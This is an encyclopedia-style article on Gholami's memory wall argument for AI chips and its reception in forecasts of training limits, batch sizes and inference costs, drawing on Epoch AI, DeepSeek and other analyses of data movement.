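# Amir Gholami's memory wall argument and its reception in AI scaling and compute forecasting

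## The argument of 2021 and 2024 and the numbers behind it

The memory wall is the growing gap between how fast a computer chip can calculate and how fast data can reach it. Computer architects have used the term since the 1990s. Amir Gholami and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, applied it to artificial intelligence in an essay of 29 March 2021. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) made the fuller case in *AI and Memory Wall*, published in the May–June 2024 issue of IEEE Micro, a magazine about chip and system design. They argue that the arithmetic speed of AI chips is growing much faster than their ability to move data, so memory increasingly limits AI, most of all when a finished model is answering users.

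Gholami was a research scientist at Berkeley in 2022, according to a speaker's biography (UXL Foundation, *Amir Gholami AI HPC 2022*, 2022). He had earlier been on the Nvidia team that first made it possible to train neural networks with 16-bit numbers, which is one reason calculation improved so much faster than memory. Kurt Keutzer, who co-wrote both texts, is a Berkeley professor and a former chief technology officer of Synopsys, which makes chip-design software (UXL Foundation, *Kurt Keutzer AI HPC 2022*, 2022). Zhewei Yao, Sehoon Kim and Michael Mahoney also worked on both, and Coleman Hooper joined for the 2024 paper.

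A chip's peak FLOPS is its top calculating speed, the most floating-point operations (roughly, additions and multiplications) it can do in a second. FLOP, without the final S, is a count of operations. Memory capacity is the number of bytes a chip's main memory can hold, and memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between that memory and the chip. Interconnect bandwidth is the same measure for traffic between chips. Most computers use DRAM as their main memory, and large AI chips use a form of it called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM beside the processor in the same package. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that one stack of the newest generation, HBM4, moves up to 2,048 gigabytes a second and holds up to 64 gibibytes, and that Nvidia's Rubin processor carries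 eight stacks.

### The older idea

The worry is much older than AI chips. Ousterhout (1990), in *Why Aren't Operating Systems Getting Faster As Fast as Hardware?*, ran benchmarks on ten machines and found that the faster the processor, the worse its memory copying looked relative to its speed. Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, gave the problem its name and a formula. A processor keeps data it has used in a cache, a small fast memory, and goes out to DRAM only when the cache lacks what it needs. If p is the share of accesses that the cache can serve, t_c the cache's access time and t_m that of DRAM, the average access takes

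t_avg = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m

Wulf and McKee assumed that one instruction in five uses memory, the low end of the usual range. Once the average memory access takes longer than five instructions, a faster processor no longer helps because it is always waiting for memory. They also assumed that processor speed improves by 80% a year and DRAM speed by 7%, that the cache miss rate is 1%, and that DRAM starts out four times slower than the cache. Under these assumptions, the average access takes 1.52 processor cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010.

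Gholami and colleagues retell this example slightly wrong. They take the 20% as the share of data missing from the cache, but Wulf and McKee meant the share of instructions that access memory. The error does not affect the argument about AI. A more serious weakness is the original's assumption of a fixed miss rate, though Wulf and McKee themselves wrote that their prediction was "probably wrong too". In *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, Anton Ertl, a computer scientist in Vienna, points out that the miss rate depends on the program, and that a long computation that keeps returning to the same data hardly waits for DRAM. He accepts that the gap is widening but denies that every program must be limited by it. Growth rates alone therefore cannot show whether memory will limit AI, because that also depends on how often a neural network reuses the data it fetches.

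### Growth in hardware and in demand

Gholami and colleagues express growth as a two-year rate, the factor by which a quantity grows every two years. They give two-year rates for hardware, based on about 20 years of server chips, along with the total growth over that period. Compounding the rates ten times gives the same totals, apart from rounding.

| Quantity | Two-year rate | Ten steps | Total quoted for 20 years |
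|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOPS | 3.0x | 59,049x | 60,000x |
| DRAM bandwidth | 1.6x | 110x | 100x |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1.4x | 29x | 30x |

By the quoted totals, arithmetic speed grew 600 times more than memory bandwidth and 2,000 times more than the bandwidth between chips. The line for peak FLOPS starts from the R10000, the 1990s system used to report the training cost of LeNet-5, Yann LeCun's 1998 network for reading handwritten digits. The other two lines show bandwidth across successive generations of memory and interconnect.

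By their figures, demand from Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, grew much faster. Between 2018 and 2022, the number of parameters (the values, also called weights, that a model learns in training) grew by a factor of 410 every two years, and training compute (the number of operations needed to train a model) grew by a factor of 750, a pace that did not last. The memory of a single GPU, the kind of processor on which most AI runs, only doubled every two years.

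All these rates are slopes of linear regressions on the points in the paper's graphs, and on the demand side the points are few and scattered. Among the language models that Gholami and colleagues compiled, those with a parameter count range from the original Transformer of December 2017, with 65 million parameters, to OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion) and Google's GShard (600 billion) in mid-2020. From GPT-1 in June 2018 to GPT-3 in May 2020, the parameter count grew by a factor of about 1,600 and the training compute by about 5,400, much faster than the fitted rates. Yet ELECTRA Large, from March 2020, was no bigger than BERT Large from a year and a half earlier. The slope therefore depends a good deal on which models are included. Gholami and colleagues left recommendation systems out of the parameter fit, though Baidu already had one with ten trillion parameters, and they left reinforcement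 learning out of the compute figures because most of its computation goes into running the simulated environment. To put chips on the same graph as models, they divided each GPU's memory by six as a rough upper bound on the largest model it could train, which lowers the line without changing its slope.

A model that outgrows one chip's memory must be split across several chips, which exchange data over the interconnect, whose bandwidth is the slowest-growing of the three hardware quantities. Even when a model fits on one chip, its weights still have to move from main memory to the arithmetic units. Specialised circuits such as Nvidia's Tensor Cores finish their calculations in a few cycles and then sit idle until more data arrives.

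The comparison of 410 with 2 supports the argument less than it seems to. It shows that single chips fell behind the models, but a developer can buy more chips, and each one adds memory capacity and bandwidth. Whether a whole cluster also falls behind depends on the interconnect and on how much data the chips need to exchange. Gholami and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about how far the problem has progressed. In the abstract, they describe memory as already the primary bottleneck, particularly in serving, but in the conclusion they write that it "will soon become" the main limit in serving.

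### Arithmetic intensity and the profiling experiment

The measure that connects a chip to a program is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations done for each byte moved from memory:

arithmetic intensity = operations ÷ bytes moved

A standard way to use it is the roofline model. In the form found in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, the speed a program can reach is at most

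min(P_peak, B × I)

where P_peak is peak FLOPS, B is memory bandwidth and I is the program's arithmetic intensity. Suppose a chip can do 1,000 trillion operations a second and move 4 trillion bytes a second. A program needs at least 250 operations per byte to keep that chip busy. Above the threshold the program is compute-bound, and a chip with more FLOPS would run it faster. Below it the program is memory-bound and more FLOPS would do nothing. The threshold is simply peak FLOPS divided by bandwidth, so on the Berkeley rates it rises by 3.0 ÷ 1.6, or nearly 1.9 times, every two years. A program that never changes can become memory-bound just because the hardware around it improves unevenly.

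Gholami and colleagues compared three language models to see where they fall. BERT-Base and BERT-Large are encoders, which take in a whole text at once and suit tasks such as classification. GPT-2 is a decoder, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has the same 12 layers and the same width as BERT-Base, so the two models differ mainly in how they run. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2023) give the numbers behind the graphs in *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference*, a longer survey by much of the same group. They assume 8-bit precision (one byte for each stored value) and a batch size of 1 (one request at a time).

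| Tokens | Model | Operations (billions) | Bytes moved (billions) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | BERT-Base | 22.4 | 0.14 | 160 |
| 128 | GPT-2 | 22.1 | 11.08 | 2 |
| 512 | BERT-Base | 97.0 | 0.42 | 231 |
| 512 | GPT-2 | 92.2 | 46.17 | 2 |
| 4,096 | BERT-Base | 1,323.7 | 11.22 | 118 |
| 4,096 | GPT-2 | 1,012.0 | 507.80 | 2 |

At 128 tokens the two models do almost the same amount of arithmetic, but GPT-2 moves about 80 times as many bytes. Each model's 12 layers hold about 85 million weights, or 85 million bytes at 8 bits per weight. BERT-Base reads the weights once and applies each to all 128 tokens. GPT-2 must finish each token before starting the next, so it reads all the weights 128 times, which moves 10.9 billion bytes, nearly its entire total. Each time GPT-2 reads a weight, it uses it for one multiplication and one addition, so its arithmetic intensity stays at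 2 operations per byte whatever the length of the text. At 16 bits per weight it would be about 1.

They then timed the models on an Intel Gold 6242, a server CPU. GPT-2 was the slowest at every length, even though BERT-Large does more arithmetic and has twice as many layers, which are also wider. Ranking the three models by operation count would therefore have given the wrong order for their speed.

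How much does the experiment prove? Only the running times come from measurement. The bytes are a calculation, and a generous one, since it assumes that the chip's local memory can hold both matrices of each multiplication. The times alone could also reflect the overhead of doing many small steps one after another. Kim and colleagues did build a separate analytical model of an AI accelerator, and it gave similar trends, which supports their explanation. A CPU is also an odd place to look for an AI chip's bottleneck, though this probably works in the authors' favour: by their own account a CPU has about a tenth of the peak FLOPS of a GPU and copes better with memory-bound work, so the mismatch on a GPU should be larger. The mechanism seems to me-

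### Where the result applies

Kim and colleagues gave GPT-2 no prompt, and a chatbot always has one.

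## Limits to larger training runs: the debate from 2021

Training is closer to the BERT case than to the GPT-2 case. It uses each weight for thousands of tokens at once, so memory bandwidth seldom limits its speed. The debate about training therefore began with memory capacity and moved on to the effects of splitting a single run across more and more chips.

### Memory capacity and ZeRO-Infinity

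Within weeks of Gholami's essay, Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues at Microsoft (2021) proposed a way around the capacity problem. They wrote in *ZeRO-Infinity* that "we are now arriving at the GPU memory wall", citing the essay, but used the term only for memory capacity. By their count, the largest dense models (those that use all their weights for every token) had grown more than 1,000-fold in three years, while the memory of a single GPU had grown 5-fold, from 16 to 80 gigabytes.

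Training a model takes far more memory than storing its weights. For each parameter, the system stores a 16-bit weight and a 16-bit gradient, which shows how to change that weight, at 2 bytes each. The optimizer, which makes the changes, keeps 32-bit copies of both and two running averages, at 4 bytes each. That comes to 20 bytes per parameter, or 20 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. Nvidia's V100 GPU holds 32 gigabytes, so such a model would need more than 600 of them just to store these values.

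ZeRO-Infinity moves this material to cheaper storage. A server with 16 V100s has half a terabyte of GPU memory, but it also has 1.5 terabytes of ordinary CPU memory and 28 terabytes of solid-state drives. The 20 terabytes fit on the drives of one server. The drives are slow, though. A V100 reads its own memory at 600 to 900 gigabytes a second, and when all 16 read from the drives together, each gets 1.6. The team estimated the cost of slow data with

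efficiency = (I × B) ÷ (I × B + P)

where I is arithmetic intensity, B is the bandwidth of the link and P is the speed the GPU reaches when it never waits for data. For weights and gradients, I equals the number of tokens each GPU processes per update. With 1,024 tokens and a GPU that reaches 70 trillion operations a second, B has to be about 70 gigabytes a second for the GPU to spend even half its time calculating.

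The system gets closer to such rates by having all the GPUs read from slow storage in parallel. It splits each layer's weights into one slice per GPU. Each GPU fetches its own slice, and the GPUs then exchange slices over the much faster links between them. While the GPUs compute one layer, the system is already fetching the next, which hides part of the delay.

Rajbhandari and colleagues fitted a model with 32 trillion parameters on 512 V100s, about 50 times the previous maximum. They measured speed only up to 20 trillion parameters, where each GPU managed 34 trillion operations a second, compared with 49 trillion at best. By the later rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, training the 20-trillion-parameter model on those GPUs would take more than 80,000 years. The team wrote that such models still needed "massive leaps in compute". They also calculated that GPUs ten times faster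 would need ten times the bandwidth between them, 700 gigabytes a second instead of 70. Interconnect bandwidth is the slowest-growing of Gholami's three hardware quantities, so their way around the capacity limit runs into a bandwidth limit.

### Epoch AI's growth rates

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models and chips, provided a check on Gholami's 2021 rates in *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). The paper covers 47 AI accelerators from 2010 to 2023 and gives doubling times, which convert to two-year rates as follows. The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of Epoch's estimates.

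| Quantity | Gholami's two-year rate | Epoch's doubling time | Epoch's two-year rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOPS | 3.0x | 2.3 years | 1.8x | 1.7x to 1.9x |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6x | 4.1 years | 1.4x | 1.3x to 1.6x |
| Memory capacity of one chip | 2x | 4 years | 1.4x | 1.3x to 1.6x |

Gholami's and Epoch's growth rates for memory bandwidth are close, but their rates for arithmetic differ widely, and the difference compounds. Over 20 years, arithmetic grows 600 times as much as memory bandwidth by Gholami's totals, and about 14 times as much at Epoch's rates.

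Much of the difference between Epoch's growth rate of 1.8x every two years and Gholami's 3.0x comes from numerical precision. Epoch tracked 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) throughout, whereas Gholami's line uses each chip's top speed, which on recent chips is a low-precision figure. Epoch estimated separately that switching from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit Tensor Cores makes a chip 8 times faster on average, and 15 times faster on Nvidia's H100. Over twenty years, Epoch's 32-bit rate gives growth of about 415x. Multiplying that by 8 or 15 raises the two-year rate to between 2.2x and 2.4x, which accounts for a little under half of the difference. If the switch is instead counted within the 13 years Epoch studied, the rate rises to between 2.5x and 2.8x, which accounts for most of it. The rest probably comes from the starting point, since Gholami's line begins with a general-purpose machine of the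 1990s and Epoch's data begin with GPUs.

A 16-bit number also takes half as many bytes as a 32-bit one, so the switch that made the H100's arithmetic 15 times faster doubled how many numbers its memory could deliver each second. The ratio of arithmetic speed to numbers delivered therefore rose by a factor of 7.5. A graph of operations against bytes overstates that part of the problem by a factor of two.

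Epoch did not fit a trend for interconnect bandwidth. A trend is hard to fit to its data because the growth rate depends on which links are compared. PCIe, the standard link inside a server, went from 32 gigabytes a second in 2011 to 128 in 2023, or about 1.3x every two years. Nvidia's own link, NVLink, reached 900 on the H100. Going from PCIe in 2011 to NVLink on the H100 gives 1.7x every two years. Gholami's 1.4x lies between the two rates.

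Epoch AI calls the slower growth of memory "a common finding" and cites a 2009 paper on the "bandwidth wall". It does not name Gholami in the text or footnotes. Its data therefore independently support the direction of his claim, though with a much smaller gap between compute and memory growth at fixed precision.

### Why larger runs cut the work into smaller pieces

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, built a model to estimate when data movement will limit training on a whole cluster, which growth rates for single chips do not show. They do not cite the memory wall papers either. Their reference list includes Gholami only as a co-author of a paper on an optimizer.

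Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two square matrices with sides of length d takes d³ multiply-and-add steps and moves about 3d² numbers. The arithmetic intensity, or work done per number moved, is therefore d ÷ 3, which is low for small matrices. At 8-bit precision, an H100 needs matrices about 900 numbers wide to keep its arithmetic units busy.

Larger training runs tend to give each GPU smaller matrices to multiply. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with ten times the parameters also trains on ten times the tokens, so it needs a hundred times the compute. If the run still has to finish in three months, it needs about a hundred times the GPUs. But the arithmetic in one layer for one batch (the tokens processed per update) grows only about tenfold, so each multiplication has to be split into smaller pieces across more GPUs.

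Developers can divide the work among GPUs in several ways, and each requires the GPUs to exchange different data. If GPUs take different parts of the batch, they must combine their gradients once per update. If they take different layers, some sit idle until earlier layers finish. Splitting the matrices themselves is the most demanding, because the GPUs must exchange results after every one or two multiplications. If a model contains many specialised sub-networks, called experts, developers can also place these on different GPUs. The most efficient plan for a very large run combines all the available methods, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a program that searches for the fastest combination.

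They placed the efficient limit where a cluster's utilization, the share of peak FLOPS it actually uses, drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For dense models and three-month runs, the limit was 3e27 FLOP on the V100, 3e28 on the later A100, and 2e28 on the H100, which is newer and faster than the A100.

Why would a faster chip have a lower limit? It finishes its piece of work sooner, so it needs a bigger piece to stay busy while data moves, and with bigger pieces fewer chips can share the run. Where bandwidth is the constraint and the weights sit in main memory, their equations combine to

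efficient limit ∝ (network bandwidth)⁴ × (memory bandwidth)² ÷ (peak FLOPS)⁴

with batch size, number of layers and training time held fixed. From the A100 server to the H100 server, 16-bit arithmetic became 3.2 times faster, the network between servers 2 times and memory 2.2 times. Those ratios lower the limit by about a quarter, which matches the simulated drop once rounding is taken into account.

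This is the strongest support for Gholami's argument about training. If his three rates held, the efficient limit would fall about eightfold every two years, just as developers wanted larger runs. But long-term rates need not hold from one GPU generation to the next. From the V100 to the A100, network bandwidth per server grew fourfold while arithmetic throughput grew only 2.5 times, and the simulated limit rose tenfold.

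### The latency wall

Beyond the efficient limit, a developer can still train faster by buying more GPUs, though doubling the cluster raises its total speed by perhaps 60 or 70%. More GPUs cannot reduce latency, which is the minimum delay before any result arrives, no matter how little data moves.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a plainer account of the same model, gives the derivation. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens. With B tokens in each batch, it needs 20N ÷ B updates, one after another. If the whole run may last t seconds, each update can take at most

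t × B ÷ (20 × N)

Within an update, data passes forward through every layer and then back. With two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, that makes 4 × L multiplications in sequence for a model with L layers. If each takes at least the latency t_lat, the update cannot be shorter than 4 × L × t_lat. Putting the two together gives

N ≤ t × B ÷ (80 × L × t_lat)

Epoch assumed a three-month training run, 4 million tokens per batch, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. About half of that latency is the shortest time Erdil and Schneider-Joseph could measure for a matrix multiplication on an A100, and the rest allows for network delays. Under these assumptions, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters, and training it on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 2e31 FLOP. Each complete update, forward and back through all 120 layers, would have to finish in about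 4 milliseconds. In 2024 training runs, a single matrix multiplication on one GPU typically took between 1 and 10 milliseconds.

The wall differs from the one Gholami described, because more memory bandwidth would not move it. Hardware would have to improve in both latency and network bandwidth, and according to Epoch AI, latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant hardware property. In the simulations, cutting every latency tenfold raised the H100's efficient limit only to 1e29 FLOP, and extending NVLink speeds across the whole cluster raised it to 4e29. Both changes together raised it to 5e31.

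Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the uncertainty in both limits at one or two orders of magnitude. The limits depend on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. They also assume that GPUs never fail, which makes them too high. The assumption of 20 tokens per parameter also makes them too high if a developer trains a smaller model on more text, because that requires more sequential updates and leaves smaller matrices to divide among GPUs.

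### Larger batches

The batch is where the estimate is most open to challenge. A larger batch means fewer updates in sequence and larger matrices to share out, so it relieves latency and bandwidth at once. The difficulty is that the gradient is an estimate from a sample of text. Once the sample is large enough to give a clear direction, more tokens add little. McCandlish and colleagues (2018) proposed that the improvement from one update is

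maximum improvement ÷ (1 + b_noise ÷ b)

where b is the batch size and b_noise measures how noisy the gradient is. At b = b_noise an update achieves half of what an infinitely large batch would. Researchers call this the critical batch size, and it grows as the model gets better.

The efficient limit depends mainly on how fast the critical batch size grows with training compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it rises with the sixth root of compute, which gives about 27 million tokens for a run of 2e28 FLOP. Days before they published, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported faster growth, which would allow the same run a batch of about 105 million tokens and raise the limit from 2e28 to about 3e30 FLOP. Still faster growth, reported by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, would raise it to 3e33 FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered this "rather optimistic", partly because many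 of DeepSeek's models had trained on more text than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter calls for.

Choosing a different published batch rule can thus change the limit by a factor of 150 or far more, while moving from the A100 to the H100 changed it by a factor of less than two. The 2e28 forecast is only as reliable as its assumption about batches. The limit's dependence on bandwidth is more certain, since it follows from how matrix multiplication works.

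### How close the largest runs are

In 2024 Epoch expected training runs to reach 2e28 FLOP in "around 3 years". It started from a largest known run of 5e25 FLOP and growth of 4 to 5 times a year. That 400-fold increase would take 4.3 years at 4x and 3.7 years at 5x, so counting from November 2024, runs would reach 2e28 FLOP between mid-2028 and early 2029. Epoch's estimate is about right only if growth is counted from the release of the largest model of the time, presumably Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023.

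Runs have since grown at about the expected pace. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 1e26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. By mid-2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4, at about 5e26. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures from October that put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 1e27. That is 20 times the 2024 record and a twentieth of the efficient limit, so on a logarithmic scale developers covered half the distance in just under two years. At 4 to 5 times a year, another 20-fold rise would take about two years and reach the limit in late 2028.

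Not every leading developer is pursuing such large training runs. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, relays Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than 1e26 FLOP, though a reply points out that its largest models may have used more. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives reasons for smaller runs that are unrelated to moving data: companies put much of their compute into experiments with training methods, and Grok 4's larger training run did not make it markedly better than its rivals. No known run is yet large enough to test the predicted fall in utilization.

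### Data movement beside power, chips and data

In a separate 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each constraint would allow by 2030 and concluded that 2e29 FLOP was likely to be feasible.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power for sites spread across the US | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Supply of chips | 1e29 to 5e30 |
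| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Bandwidth between data centres | 3e29 to 2e31 |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch expected power to run short first and chips second, with the production of high-bandwidth memory among the constraints on chip supply. It expected data movement to become a limit much later. Its range for the latency limit starts above the top of its range for the power limit, and it did not expect the links between data centres to be a major obstacle.

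The feasible run of 2e29 is nevertheless ten times the efficient limit that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph published a few months later. Much of the difference comes from training time. They allowed three months for a run, and the 2030 report allowed two to nine. In their equations the efficient limit grows with the square of the training time, so a nine-month run would raise it ninefold, to about 1.8e29. But Epoch also noted that runs rarely exceed six months, because the hardware and methods go out of date, and six months gives only 8e28. A developer who went past that limit on H100s, without larger batches or faster links, would need extra GPUs to make up for idle time, which would use more of the power and chips that Epoch expected to run short first.

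## Inference costs and serving capacity, 2024 to 2026

The predicted limits on training are still untested, but moving data already accounts for much of the cost of each answer during inference, when a finished model is run.

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, much as BERT did with its input in Gholami's comparison. In decode, it generates the reply one token at a time, rereading its weights at each step as GPT-2 did. At each step it also rereads the KV cache, which stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for all earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Ma and Patterson, both of Google, describe prefill as often limited by arithmetic and decode as limited by memory.

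Companies pay for chips by the hour and sell tokens, so time a chip spends waiting for memory makes each token more expensive. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, estimated that even with short texts, arithmetic utilization is three to five times lower when a model generates output tokens (decode) than when it processes input tokens (prefill). A threefold gap matched the ratio between OpenAI's output and input token prices for GPT-4o. Erdil, who also co-wrote the 2024 model of training limits, does not cite Gholami and starts from earlier work on serving Transformers.

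### Sharing the weights among requests

The usual remedy is batching, which means processing several requests together so that they share each reading of the weights. For one GPU and short texts, Erdil gives

time per token = max(p × N ÷ B, 2 × N × b ÷ C)

where N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, b the batch size (here the number of requests) and C peak FLOPS. The first term is the time needed to read the weights once, and the second is the time needed for the arithmetic.

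Take a model with 72 billion parameters at 8 bits each, on an H100 that moves 3.3 trillion bytes a second and does 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Reading the weights takes about 22 milliseconds. Calculating one token takes 144 billion operations, or 0.07 milliseconds. With a single request, the arithmetic units would therefore work for about 0.3% of the time. The two terms become equal when

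b = p × C ÷ (2 × B)

which comes to 300 requests. At the $2 an hour that Erdil assumes for an H100, a million tokens cost about $12 with one request at a time and 4 cents with 300. Each user gets about 46 tokens a second in both cases. Beyond 300, replies slow down and the cost stops falling.

Memory capacity limits how far batching can address Gholami's GPT-2 result, which assumed one request at a time. Batching 300 requests raises the 2 operations per byte to 600, the ratio the H100 needs. But each request also needs its own KV cache, and the weights already fill 72 of the chip's 80 gigabytes. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model of this size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, needs 328 kilobytes of cache per token at 16-bit precision. The remaining 8 gigabytes therefore hold about 24,000 tokens, or 80 per request, including the prompt. Storing the cache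 at 8 bits would raise that to only 160.

Adding GPUs makes room for more cache. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory and needs only one copy of the weights, which leaves room for about 5,800 tokens of cache per request. But the GPUs have to read all that cache at every step. When memory is full, the reading takes 24 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 3. Each request has its own cache, so a larger batch means more cache to read. In this example, the GPUs read more cache than weights once requests average more than about 730 tokens. Reiner Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX, also says in a lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast that batch size affects the time spent fetching cache but not the time spent fetching weights.

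Batching therefore solves the weight problem for a provider with many simultaneous users and short texts, but not the cache problem. It also does not make any single reply faster.

Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Because different requests use different experts, the hardware must read nearly all the weights to serve a large batch, but it does only a small part of the arithmetic a dense model of the same size would require. By the same formula, a batch on H100s would need about 5,400 requests, rather than the 300 for a dense model, before the arithmetic took as long as reading the weights.

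Nvidia has addressed the capacity problem much as Microsoft did for training, by moving data to cheaper storage. According to TrendForce (2026), Nvidia's Dynamo software, released in March 2025, moves rarely used cache to CPU memory and solid-state drives. A storage system that the company introduced in January 2026 adds about 9,600 terabytes per rack. Saving the cache lets a chatbot resume an old conversation without reprocessing it, but generating each new token still requires reading through the conversation's cache.

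### Long texts and smaller caches

Attention is the part of a Transformer that compares a new token with the earlier ones. It does so through many parallel units called heads. In most recent open models, several heads share one set of keys and values, which makes the cache smaller. When the cache dominates, Erdil shows that the arithmetic intensity of decode is at most

2 × g ÷ p

where g is the number of heads that share a set and p is the bytes per stored value. Batch size does not appear in the formula. At 16 bits with no sharing, the result is 1 operation per byte, against the 300 or so that an H100 needs for 16-bit arithmetic. Leading open models with conventional attention had groups of 4 to 12 heads, so even the best of them reached only 12.

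Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, reads 36 gigabytes of cache for each token it writes at a context length of 100,000 tokens. Erdil calculates that the reading time alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens, and that adding more requests does not reduce that cost.

This is the strongest case for Gholami's argument in serving, and it became more important as models took on longer tasks. Ma and Patterson list several trends that increase the need for both memory capacity and bandwidth: mixture-of-experts models, reasoning models (which write out long chains of thought before answering), long contexts, image and video data, and document retrieval. The only trend they list that mainly needs more arithmetic is diffusion, which produces a whole output at once and then refines it.

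But the size of the cache is a design choice. Zhao and colleagues, all at DeepSeek, compared the cache size of their model with that of two others at 16-bit precision. The last column multiplies their figures by 100,000.

| Model | KV cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB | 33 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 52 GB |

DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short vector per token and stores only that vector. By Erdil's count, the model then does about four times as much arithmetic in attention, and he found that such models often become limited by arithmetic at context lengths of only ten thousand tokens. DeepSeek changed the model to suit chips with plenty of arithmetic capacity and too little bandwidth, a kind of change that forecasters cannot predict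 from hardware growth rates.

DeepSeek's paper is also one of the few in this debate that cite Gholami's 2024 article directly. It contrasts memory demand that grows by more than 1,000% a year with HBM capacity that grows by less than 50%. These seem to be loose roundings of Gholami's figures rather than new measurements. His growth rate of 410x every two years comes to about 20x a year, and his doubling of GPU memory every two years comes to 41% a year. DeepSeek-V3 itself does not fit the claimed growth in demand, since it has less than four times as many parameters as GPT-3, which came out four and a half years earlier.

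### The speed of a single reply

Many users want fast replies as well as cheap ones. A provider can speed up decode by splitting the weights across several GPUs, each of which then reads only its share. But the GPUs have to combine their results several times per layer, and the delay grows with their number. In Erdil's simplified model for large dense models, the shortest possible time per token is roughly

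3 × (L × n × t_hop)^(2/3) × (p × N ÷ B)^(1/3)

where L is the number of layers, n the number of exchanges per layer and t_hop the delay between two GPUs. Bandwidth enters only as a cube root, so doubling it shortens the time by about 20%. Halving the delay between GPUs shortens it by 37%. Chips from the company Groq offered a rough check. They had up to 80 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, 24 times as much as an H100, but served models only two to three times as fast as the quickest provider on Nvidia hardware. The cube root of 24 is 2.9.

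Erdil concludes that latency matters more than memory bandwidth for the fastest replies when texts are short. Ma and Patterson also consider latency more important than interconnect bandwidth in decode, because the chips exchange many small messages. These conclusions weaken Gholami's account of speed more than his account of cost, because serving large batches cheaply still depends on how much data the chips can move.

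Providers also depart from the ideal batch size because customers want speed. In one calculation that puts a high value on speed, Erdil uses his fuller model to estimate the cost of serving Llama 3 70B, at 8 bits per weight, in batches of 109 on seven H100s. Each user gets 99 tokens a second, and a million tokens cost 37 cents, about nine times the ideal figure in the single-GPU example. Speculative decoding avoids part of this trade-off. A small model predicts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass, so reading the large model's weights once can yield several tokens. Erdil estimates that this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at about the same cost if 80% of the predictions are accepted.

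Zhao and colleagues calculated how much interconnect bandwidth limits decoding speed. They assumed that DeepSeek-V3 runs with one expert on each GPU and 32 tokens per GPU at a time. Each token goes to nine experts as a list of about 7,000 numbers, with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. Over a network of 50 gigabytes a second, this exchange takes 121 microseconds. The system splits its requests into two groups so that one can compute while the other communicates, which requires two exchanges per layer. Over 61 layers, the exchanges take 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each request to at most 67 tokens a second. With Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs at 900 gigabytes a second, each exchange takes 6.7 microseconds and the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens a second.

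The second figure, which the DeepSeek team calls purely theoretical, leaves out latency. According to Erdil, starting an exchange between GPUs with Nvidia's standard software takes a fixed 6.8 microseconds, about as long as the whole transfer on the faster system. Including this delay would cut the 1,200 figure to 600 or less. The estimate still shows that a faster interconnect could help, but the gain would be well under eighteenfold.

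Direct measurements show that overheads matter even on a single GPU. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed decode for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia GPUs, one request at a time, as a robot might run them. Chen compared each time with the minimum needed to read the weights and cache at the chip's full advertised bandwidth. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B with 2,048 tokens of context:

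| GPU | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Minimum time (ms) | Measured time (ms) | Minimum as share of measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 | 51.2 | 63.2 | 81% |
| H100 | 3,350 | 4.6 | 17.0 | 27% |

The H100 has 11 times the bandwidth of the L4, a cheaper chip, but was only 3.7 times as fast. Part of the reason is that a CPU has to launch nearly 300 small programs on the GPU for each token, and these launches take up a larger share of the total time on a faster GPU. Chen tested this explanation with CUDA Graphs, which records the sequence of launches once and replays it. This cut the average time on the H100 from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds across ten fresh sessions, but made decode only 3% faster on the L4.

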